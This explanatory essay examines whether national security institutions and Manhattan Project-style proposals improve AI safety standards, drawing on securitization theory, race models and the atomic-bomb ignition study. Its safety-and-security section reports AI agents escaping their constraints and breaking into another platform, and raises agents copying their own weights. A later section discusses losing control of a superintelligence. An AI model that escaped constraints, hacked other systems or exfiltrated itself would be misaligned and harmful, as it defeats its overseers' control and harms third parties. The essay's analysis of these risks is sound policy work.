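# National security institutions and safety standards for advanced AI

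## What it means to treat AI as a security threat

National security institutions are the government bodies whose main task is defence, intelligence or the protection of the state, such as the Pentagon or the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. In 2026 they gained a formal role in United States policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group on AI policy, according to KUNR's *Trump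 names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

Does a government that treats advanced AI as a security threat get better safety standards for it? A safety standard is a stated threshold or practice, together with a way of checking it and a consequence for failing it. The question matters now partly because Congress has passed no broad federal law on AI development, so the security agencies are moving into a field with few rules. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, pointed out that the power to designate a model lies with the head of the NSA, not with a civilian standards agency as one might have expected.

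### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The US government has begun to do what academics call securitization. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set out the theory with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) collects their definitions. A speaker with authority, usually a government or a member of the political or military elite, declares that something threatens the existence of a "referent object", a thing with a legitimate claim to survival. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or a species. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that the normal rules of politics would not allow.

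Securitization requires the audience's consent. Without it, the speaker has made a "securitizing move" but the securitization has failed, according to E-International Relations, a website on world politics.

Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments manage traffic through ordinary law and budgets, while they have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and wars. Saying that a government has securitized AI therefore describes how the government acts, not how dangerous AI is.

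Wæver distrusted securitization, the process he had named. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he argued that officials who invoke security are claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and that the state and its elites ultimately define that right for themselves. He was writing against reformers who wanted to widen the idea of security to cover the environment or welfare. He warned that the word brings with it an image of threat and defence and gives the state an important role in the response, which is "not always an improvement". People who now call AI a security problem in the hope of making it safer are taking the same risk.

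McDonald's *Securitization and the Construction of Security* finds the securitization framework too narrow because it considers only the speech of dominant actors, the moment when they intervene, and the naming of threats. This is a serious gap for AI, because an agency that runs a classified test on each new model is treating AI as a security matter whether or not anyone publicly describes AI as a threat to survival.

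By the Copenhagen definition, the United States in 2026 only partly treats AI as a security threat. Clayton, who plainly speaks with authority, has called the technology a "national security issue", but the government's exceptional measures have so far added secrecy and very little compulsion. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. The danger officials stress is falling behind. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Trump has largely brushed aside warnings that AI could go rogue.

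### A threat to the nation or to humanity

A speaker can also present AI as a threat to all of humanity. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the idea of macrosecuritization, which is securitization on a scale larger than single states. The Copenhagen School had paid little attention to this scale, reasoning that states easily cast one another as threats, while someone speaking for the whole world struggles to find an audience.

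Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both kinds of appeal in 25 American texts: government documents, statements by scientists and think tanks, and press articles. They sorted passages under thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They found two kinds of language in the government texts. Threat-based language is used to name an adversary, press for urgent action and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based language is used to describe conditions that could lead to harm and to call for precautions and safety margins, mostly through familiar kinds of regulation.

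The clearest contrast is between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all coded passages and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. The report mentioned China 696 times.

The counts of codes that occur together are more relevant to standards, because they show that American texts seldom discuss rules for AI and enemies in the same passage. Across all the texts, "risk" appeared about three times as often as "threat", but alongside "regulation" it appeared more than nine times as often (66 times versus 7). "Adversary" appeared alongside "regulation" once and alongside "militarization" 18 times.

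Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions, because talking of threats is the job of defence and security bodies. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The texts with threat-based language came mostly from the first Trump administration and those with risk-based language mostly from Biden's, as the two researchers acknowledge, so party may explain as much as institution does. Subject matter also complicates the explanation, since the highest "militarization" score they report, 43.7%, belongs to a paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, a civilian research office. The counts measure vocabulary and do not show that either way of talking led to a stricter standard.

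Scientists mostly presented AI as a threat to all of humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of researchers, warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, went further in its one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was an exception. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presented the "free world" as what needed protection and China as the danger. When appeals to protect humanity compete with appeals to protect the nation, the national ones have usually won. Nathan Sears blames this on great-power rivalry in a 2023 dissertation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite.

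### Safety and security

The words "safety" and "security" overlap in everyday English, and people in AI policy often use them interchangeably. Safety is protection from harm that a system causes by accident or by its own conduct, while security is protection from people who would steal, attack or misuse the system. If an AI agent makes a payment that nobody told it to make, that is a safety failure. A security failure would be a foreign spy copying the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

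American agencies have recently made nearly the same distinction. On 16 October 2026 the NSA, the civilian standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a system of any kind or the information it holds. In a "control incident", the AI system is the source, because an agent has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so the event still counts as a cybersecurity incident.

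The National Law Review notes that one event can be a safety failure for an AI developer and a security breach for another organization, because a rogue agent may break into somebody else's system. In July 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A measure can improve security without improving safety. If a company guards its model's weights so well that no intelligence service can reach them, the model still behaves as it did before, and if it tends to exceed its instructions, it will keep doing so for every customer. Conversely, better alignment, meaning that a model more reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, makes an agent less likely to make that stray payment but does not stop someone from stealing the weights. Some measures help with both. Tight limits on what can leave a company's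 network hinder spies, and they also hinder an agent that tries to copy its own weights elsewhere, a possibility that the three agencies singled out for concern.

Security agencies have long experience with thieves and attackers, but it is much less clear that they can set good standards for an AI system that misbehaves when nobody is attacking it.

### Why standards might rise, and why they might fall

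The argument for security institutions is that when leaders describe AI as a threat, senior officials give it their attention, and money and staff follow. Security agencies also contribute secret knowledge, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks. The threat also justifies legal force against companies that would otherwise refuse to cooperate. With these resources, security institutions can write stricter standards than a small civilian office could and make companies follow them.

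Parts of this chain are quite plausible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears biological weapons made with the help of AI. Purely to protect itself, it might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. A rule that made American companies guard their model weights against China would also keep those weights from terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent of sorts. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states negotiated it only after they had given up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons.

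Domestic politics is another reason to treat AI as a security threat. Leicht observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, a March 2025 essay mostly critical of the idea, that Republicans had very little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might accept rules to make a strategic technology more reliable. On that view, safety advocates talk about security because it is the only argument that the people in power will listen to.

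Governments often impose strict rules without claiming that survival is at stake. Biden's 2023 order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such duties are standard practice for drugs and aircraft, and fall within normal politics. But they think a regime in which a government registers and monitors every system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. So when defenders of security institutions cite a standard that such an institution wrote, they also have to show that ordinary regulation would have produced a weaker one, or none.

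The same declaration of a threat also creates pressures that tend to weaken safety standards or hide their weakness. If the threat is a rival state, the natural remedy is to get ahead of it, and a government in a race has a reason to skip tests that take time. Leicht expects military competition to cause more corner-cutting than commercial competition already does. Secrecy lets officials dismiss outside experts on the ground that they don't know the real, classified capabilities, and lets them remove decisions about acceptable risk from public debate. An agency's missions can also conflict. One that wants a model's hacking skills for its own operations is badly placed to judge whether those skills are too dangerous to release. Trump has given the Super Intelligence Force a similar double task, to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of Americans.

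Leicht adds that the change is irreversible, since contractors and budget holders will defend what they have gained. That seems too strong. The Copenhagen School calls the return of an issue to ordinary political bargaining "desecuritization", and its members thought it the better course in the long term. Leicht also argues from incentives and offers few cases. He found little sign that the United States was securitizing AI, but the events of 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

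The two chains part ways over what the government thinks it is defending against. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that states which mainly fear what AI systems can do, whether through misuse or loss of control, may adopt measures that help everybody, while states which mainly fear losing to a rival will probably undermine cooperation. Clayton's remark about being first belongs to the second sort of fear. But one agency can feel both fears, and can have more money and less openness at the same time, so the general argument does not settle much. The effect on standards has to come out of particular cases, and five questions make those cases comparable, from a weapons laboratory in the 1940s to an AI benchmark today:

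1. Who sets the threshold? An institution that wants to use or promote a technology has a motive to draw the line where it catches very little.
2. What do the testers test? A test of whether a model could help a hacker does not show whether the model would start hacking unasked. This is where a security standard can pass for a safety standard.
3. Who checks the tester? It might be a legislature, a court or a separate laboratory with its own experts. An agency that marks its own work can be wrong for years, particularly if the work is secret.
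4. What follows from failure? The answer can be a ban, a delay, a lost contract or nothing. The ten practices of October 2026 are voluntary, and so lack the consequence that would make them a full safety standard.
5. Who can see the result? Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's attack skills could help an attacker. But IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, noted that the executive order does not settle how much the government will disclose even about the factors behind its threshold. Between full publication and a locked safe there are many possible readers, including the developer, members of Congress with a clearance and independent researchers, and it matters a good deal which of them get to look.

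## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The most far-reaching proposal for giving security institutions power over AI is for the state to build the most advanced systems itself. Advocates take as their model the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made a similar programme for AI its top recommendation. The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

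The recommendation calls for speed and mentions no safety threshold. Any gain in safety would have to come from how the government ran the programme, which other writers have discussed much more.

### One project under government command

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a Manhattan Project for AI in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported, so he had a financial stake in the technology. He predicts in the chapter *IV. The Project* that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028.

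He doesn't expect outright nationalization. He thinks the government might work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture in which the leading companies "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). Even so, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where officials would vet and monitor them and limit their freedom to leave. The government would guard the model weights and data centres, and its chain of command would decide when to train the next model. The government would keep control of military uses, while companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

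Aschenbrenner's safety argument begins with his view that a private company probably cannot protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. Once a rival has the weights, safety depends mostly on the rival's precautions rather than the American developer's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the product of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project, likewise asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, raises a similar concern in a form that is easier to check, using five levels of security for model weights defined by RAND, a think tank. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only the fourth and fifth are meant to stop a hostile state.

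Aschenbrenner also blames competition. A developer that is ahead might want to use some of its lead to solve safety problems, but it can't risk it if another company will overtake it. A single project could slow down without first getting its competitors to agree.

Finally, he imagines leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months after ambiguous results from alignment tests, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He wants officials with experience of grave decisions to make that choice, rather than a chief executive or the board of a non-profit. He also wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, and he thinks Congress should know about the project, unlike the Manhattan Project in the 1940s.

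The argument about theft is the strongest of these, but it shows only that good security is necessary for safety, since a well-guarded model can still misbehave. Aschenbrenner explicitly does not rely on standards for safety itself, because he expects events to move too fast for careful evaluations and regulation. He compares the task to fighting a war. His Project would therefore replace a stated threshold with the judgement of whoever is in command, and he admits he isn't confident the government would be competent.

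### Rules inside the project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) fills in much of what Aschenbrenner leaves open. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine what would reduce the risks if the government centralized AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

Her first proposals concern reporting, since technical staff would be the first to notice a dangerous model. Staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever the project increased its effective compute by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The AI companies' own safety frameworks at the time used factors ranging from two at OpenAI to six at Google DeepMind.

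For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel, where a representative would argue for them so they could stay anonymous.

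Her plan would also let both leaders and technical staff order an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the next step is acceptably safe. A board of technical experts would rule on each case, and Congress would give the board legal power to block the training of a new model. Separate teams would manage and measure risks, so that no team evaluated its own work.

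This is close to a real safety standard because it has independent checkers and a consequence for failure, but it lacks thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse says the science of evaluating models is not yet mature enough to set them, so she recommends an early research effort and very cautious limits in the meantime. A government that had launched a project to get AGI first would also have to accept a board that could stop it. She sensibly asks its leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race, but it is hard to guarantee that they would.

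The state also may not have to own the project for any of this to work, since Congress could give a similar board power over private developers. State control would add security and end domestic competition, but the safety rules would need separate legislation either way.

### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI with its allies and private companies. He mainly compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin developed in an American-led programme with several allied governments. Countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would contribute money, talent and their part of the chip supply chain. The computing cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it. If a pilot project succeeded, chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time,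 and the remaining private and national projects would join it.

Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely national project and against private companies on seven counts.

| What a project should be | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Protected against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Shown to be safe before use | Allied | National | Private |
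| Free of a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Unlikely to provoke a war | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard for its owner to abuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Likely to happen at all | Private | National | Allied |

The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The national project does strikingly poorly. It ranks first only on security, and he thinks it is more likely than private companies to provoke other states.

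Belfield expects an alliance to be safer because partners want evidence. A government that has to persuade other governments and investors to stay in must produce risk assessments and test results that they can read. It could even show edited versions to adversaries, to reassure them that nobody was preparing a surprise attack. An official at the top of a closed hierarchy can decide with much less evidence. He adds that secrecy helped to produce Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead.

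Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and its allies to accept being notified or consulted, though they could threaten to withdraw. He also thinks security strict enough to keep out foreign states would be hard on staff, slow research and drive some people away. At many government facilities, people work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, and officials may ask about their finances and sex lives.

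### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats AI as a matter of national security but rejects a race for dominance. Dan Hendrycks is a prominent advocate of AI safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with a large defence contract. The paper focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

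Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one country's bid for superintelligence threatens every other country, because the country pursuing it could lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Those rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, by secretly corrupting a training run, hacking a data centre or, at the extreme, bombing it. Each government can foresee this, which should deter it from attempting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they believe it already describes the position of the AI powers.

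Under this strategy, the state would have to watch foreign AI projects and be ready to disrupt them, but it would not need to build AI itself. It would also track advanced chips, help keep model weights away from terrorists, and encourage companies to block malicious use. To keep the deterrent stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, agreeing on clear steps for escalation, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

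As a safety measure, deterrence threatens a severe penalty but leaves the threshold for it very vague. A foreign intelligence service would have to decide that a project had become dangerous enough to attack, probably without testing the model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries or criteria for success. Deterrence might slow a reckless project, but the project could still test its models badly.

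This kind of deterrence also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan. It works only if a rival can see and reach a country's data centres, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to lock them down as tightly as possible.

### What a merger does to a race

Aschenbrenner's claim that a merger would reduce corner-cutting can be put in mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. It has four main ingredients:

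- **Capability.** Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill decides the race. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
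- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Every team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose, which is known as a Nash equilibrium. The case where nobody's capability is known is the easiest to work through. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and letting somebody else win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. Against this, the team has added *ε* to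 the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*.

Suppose *μ* = 1 and there are five teams, four American companies and one Chinese company, with enmity of 0.5 between all teams. Each team chooses *s* = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the four American companies merge and enmity stays the same, the two remaining teams each choose *s* = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and the risk falls to zero.

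But the race is now between two national champions, and their governments may regard defeat as a catastrophe. If enmity rises to 1, both teams choose *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5 and the risk is 50%, so most of the merger's benefit is lost.

The other two cases need different formulas. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to 1. Averaging over the possible capabilities, still with *μ* = 1, gives these risks of disaster:

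| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, the merger barely lowers the risk if it also makes the race more hostile. It could even raise it from 60% to 67% if the five teams had started with enmity of 0.4 and full information.

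Without a foreign rival, merging all the teams would leave a single team with no competitor, which in this model has no reason to give up any safety. The safety argument for a national project is therefore strongest when no other country can compete, which is also when the national security argument for it is weakest.

Aschenbrenner has a good answer within the model, though. When capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its lead. A lead of 0.5 gives complete safety if enmity is 0.5, but half that safety if enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is equally likely to be skilled, but a merged American project might have more talent and chips than its parts had separately, and so a longer lead. Preventing theft would protect that lead. A merger would help if it increased the lead proportionally more than it increased enmity, but the model cannot be used to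 tell whether it would.

Armstrong and colleagues also found a case in which having more teams is safer. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI developers, and the model leaves out regulators, treaties and any way for a team to learn as it goes. But it shows that the number of competitors is only part of the problem, and that anything that makes the remaining two more hostile to each other reduces safety.

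### Whether the race defeats its purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against these proposals using assumptions that advocates of a race usually make. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. It argues that if all this is true, racing to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

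The first danger is war. An AI that gave decisive superiority would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. They might not attack if they didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing to build it. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at such a scale. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

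A Manhattan Project for AI could also lose control of the AI it builds. An AI that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could presumably overwhelm its owner's too. It would also have to improve extremely quickly to keep other countries from catching up, and control is likely to be hardest when improvement is fast. Even if the AI stayed under control, the small group commanding it would have enormous power at home, and secrecy would keep the public out of the decision.

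Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the great powers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint and each races only because it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The remedy is then a way to verify that nobody is secretly building superintelligence. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

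Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the reasoning about war, but they hope the threat of sabotage will prevent it, while Katzke and Futerman fear that somebody will carry out the threat. The two sides disagree mainly about how well rival governments can understand each other in a crisis, and neither side offers much evidence on that.

The weakest step in *The Manhattan Trap* is its claim that governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. A president who believes that American engineers can control a superintelligence, and that the United States can finish before anyone strikes, may well prefer to win alone. That preference would bring back the prisoner's dilemma even if the beliefs behind it were mistaken. Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because the most capable models in 2026 are commercial products and companies train them in the same kinds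 of data centre that a secret project would use.

### Who would act on a threat to humanity?

Gideon Futerman had also replied to Aschenbrenner on his own. He objected above all to the focus on protecting national security rather than humanity. By his count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Futerman thinks this language helps create the race it describes, because leaders who believe that their country's survival depends on being first will find it very hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. He also complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words.

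Futerman's historical evidence comes from Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation on why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. Sears looked at ten cases, three of them in detail:

- the international control of atomic energy
- the spread of nuclear weapons
- the prohibition of nuclear weapons
- nuclear winter
- biological weapons
- the ozone hole
- global warming
- the later "climate emergency"
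- biodiversity loss
- AI

In each case he asked whether someone with authority had presented the issue as a threat to humanity's survival, and whether states had then responded strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. If not, he counted the case as a failure of macrosecuritization. He found that failure tended to follow when the great powers could not agree that the danger to humanity came first, and that the competing argument was usually about national survival. After the Second World War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union worried more about falling behind in nuclear weapons than about the weapons themselves, and the Baruch Plan for international control failed. Futerman counts biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes.

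Sears's ten cases support Futerman's warning but don't prove it. The sample is small, some cases overlap, and at least two were still unfolding when Sears wrote. His definition of failure also includes the bad outcome, so it cannot by itself show that national framing causes bad outcomes. Evidence for that has to come from the details of each case. Biological weapons fit the thesis poorly, since national security was one reason states gave up their programmes.

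Disagreement among experts may matter as much as rivalry between states. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons came into use and stayed in use. According to its author's summary, people at the time disagreed about whether the bomb endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. The author thinks the same may apply to AI.

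Defenders of the security route reply to Futerman that most politicians show little interest in a pause or a global treaty, and that many Republicans distrust the idea of AI safety. Security officials have money, legal powers and the president's attention, so they may be the only people who can act in time. The defenders argue that critics who reject these officials should name someone else who would act. Some of these defenders don't want a Manhattan Project, though at least one expects that talking to security officials will lead to one anyway.

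Futerman answers that governments don't need to invoke survival to adopt useful measures. They can require better protection of model weights, or tests before release, through ordinary legislation. He considers the national security route worse than such legislation, even if no appeal to humanity ever succeeds. He has good grounds for his claim about what the law could do, but Congress has passed no broad law on AI development, so his alternative also has a poor record so far.

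In March 2025, Leicht questioned whether security officials were ever bound to take over AI development. He argued that AI did not need the government money and direction that the atomic bomb had needed, because private investors were paying for the build-up and competition between companies had put the United States ahead. Politicians around Trump also disliked public spending and interference with technology companies. He pointed out that computers and the internet had become strategically vital while staying largely in civilian and commercial hands.

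Leicht suspects that people predicted a takeover partly because it suited them. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to shut out newcomers, and defence contractors could expect years of steady income. Others wanted a vivid way to say that AI would be important. Once enough influential people call a takeover inevitable, think tanks and officials start to prepare for it and stop asking whether it is a good idea. Hastings-Woodhouse's report shows how this can happen without bad faith. She had good reasons to plan for a government project, but she asked how to run one, not whether to have one.

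Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, and the security agencies' move into AI policy in 2026 has partly borne it out. But the leading American companies are still separate and competing with one another. The government now tests their models but leaves the companies to build them and make most of the safety decisions.

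## Safety inside the Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

In the Manhattan Project, one secret organization was responsible for both building the atomic bomb and protecting the people the work might harm. The US Army took over atomic research in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, while huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State made the uranium and plutonium. No outside regulator had authority over any of these sites.

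### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the heat of a bomb started this reaction and the reaction sustained itself, it could spread around the world.

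Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton recalled that the two men wanted further experiments to confirm that ignition could not happen. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who soon became head of theory at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", he said in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In a shorter account from a scientist at today's Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish".

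Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who analysed it much more thoroughly. The surviving version is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. This was a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, so the report may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. Bethe insisted that the answer was clear before the test.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rates at which burning air would gain and lose energy. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

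The gain comes from fusion. The three physicists assumed that each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy in nuclear physics), the energy of the most worrying of the likely reactions. How often nuclei fuse depends on their cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so they used the full geometrical size of the nucleus, which amounts to assuming that nuclei fuse practically every time they touch.

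The loss comes from radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and no longer heats the nitrogen.

The report calls the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It falls from the thousands at lower temperatures to a minimum of about 1.6 at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb could not bring the factor that low, because a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

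A bomb would also have to heat a large volume, because fast particles would otherwise carry their energy out of the hot region before they could start new reactions. The report puts the necessary size at a sphere with a radius of 57 metres, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone need 6 × 10³² MeV. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The bomb would therefore have to split

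6 × 10³² / 5 × 10²⁶ = 1.2 million kilograms.

At most 1% of a bomb's energy comes out in a form that could heat the nuclei this way, which raises the figure to 120 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that split in the Trinity bomb.

Konopinski and his colleagues did impressive safety work. They stated the danger precisely, made pessimistic assumptions and still found an enormous margin, but they lacked data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator partly to measure this. The measurements confirmed the theory, showing that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, but they came years after the test that had relied on that theory. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters were not directly told why anyone wanted the measurements.

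### The odds of three in a million

Popular accounts often attach a probability to this story. The novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's telling, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of that.

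Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He wrote in the 1970s that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. LA-602 partly supports him, since it compares two rates and contains no probability. A figure like three in a million could only be somebody's guess at the chance that the whole analysis was wrong. Nautilus points out that nobody could be certain of the figures before the first explosion.

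If Compton did set this threshold, he set it for about 2.3 billion people who knew nothing about it. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. No legislature considered whether to accept that risk.

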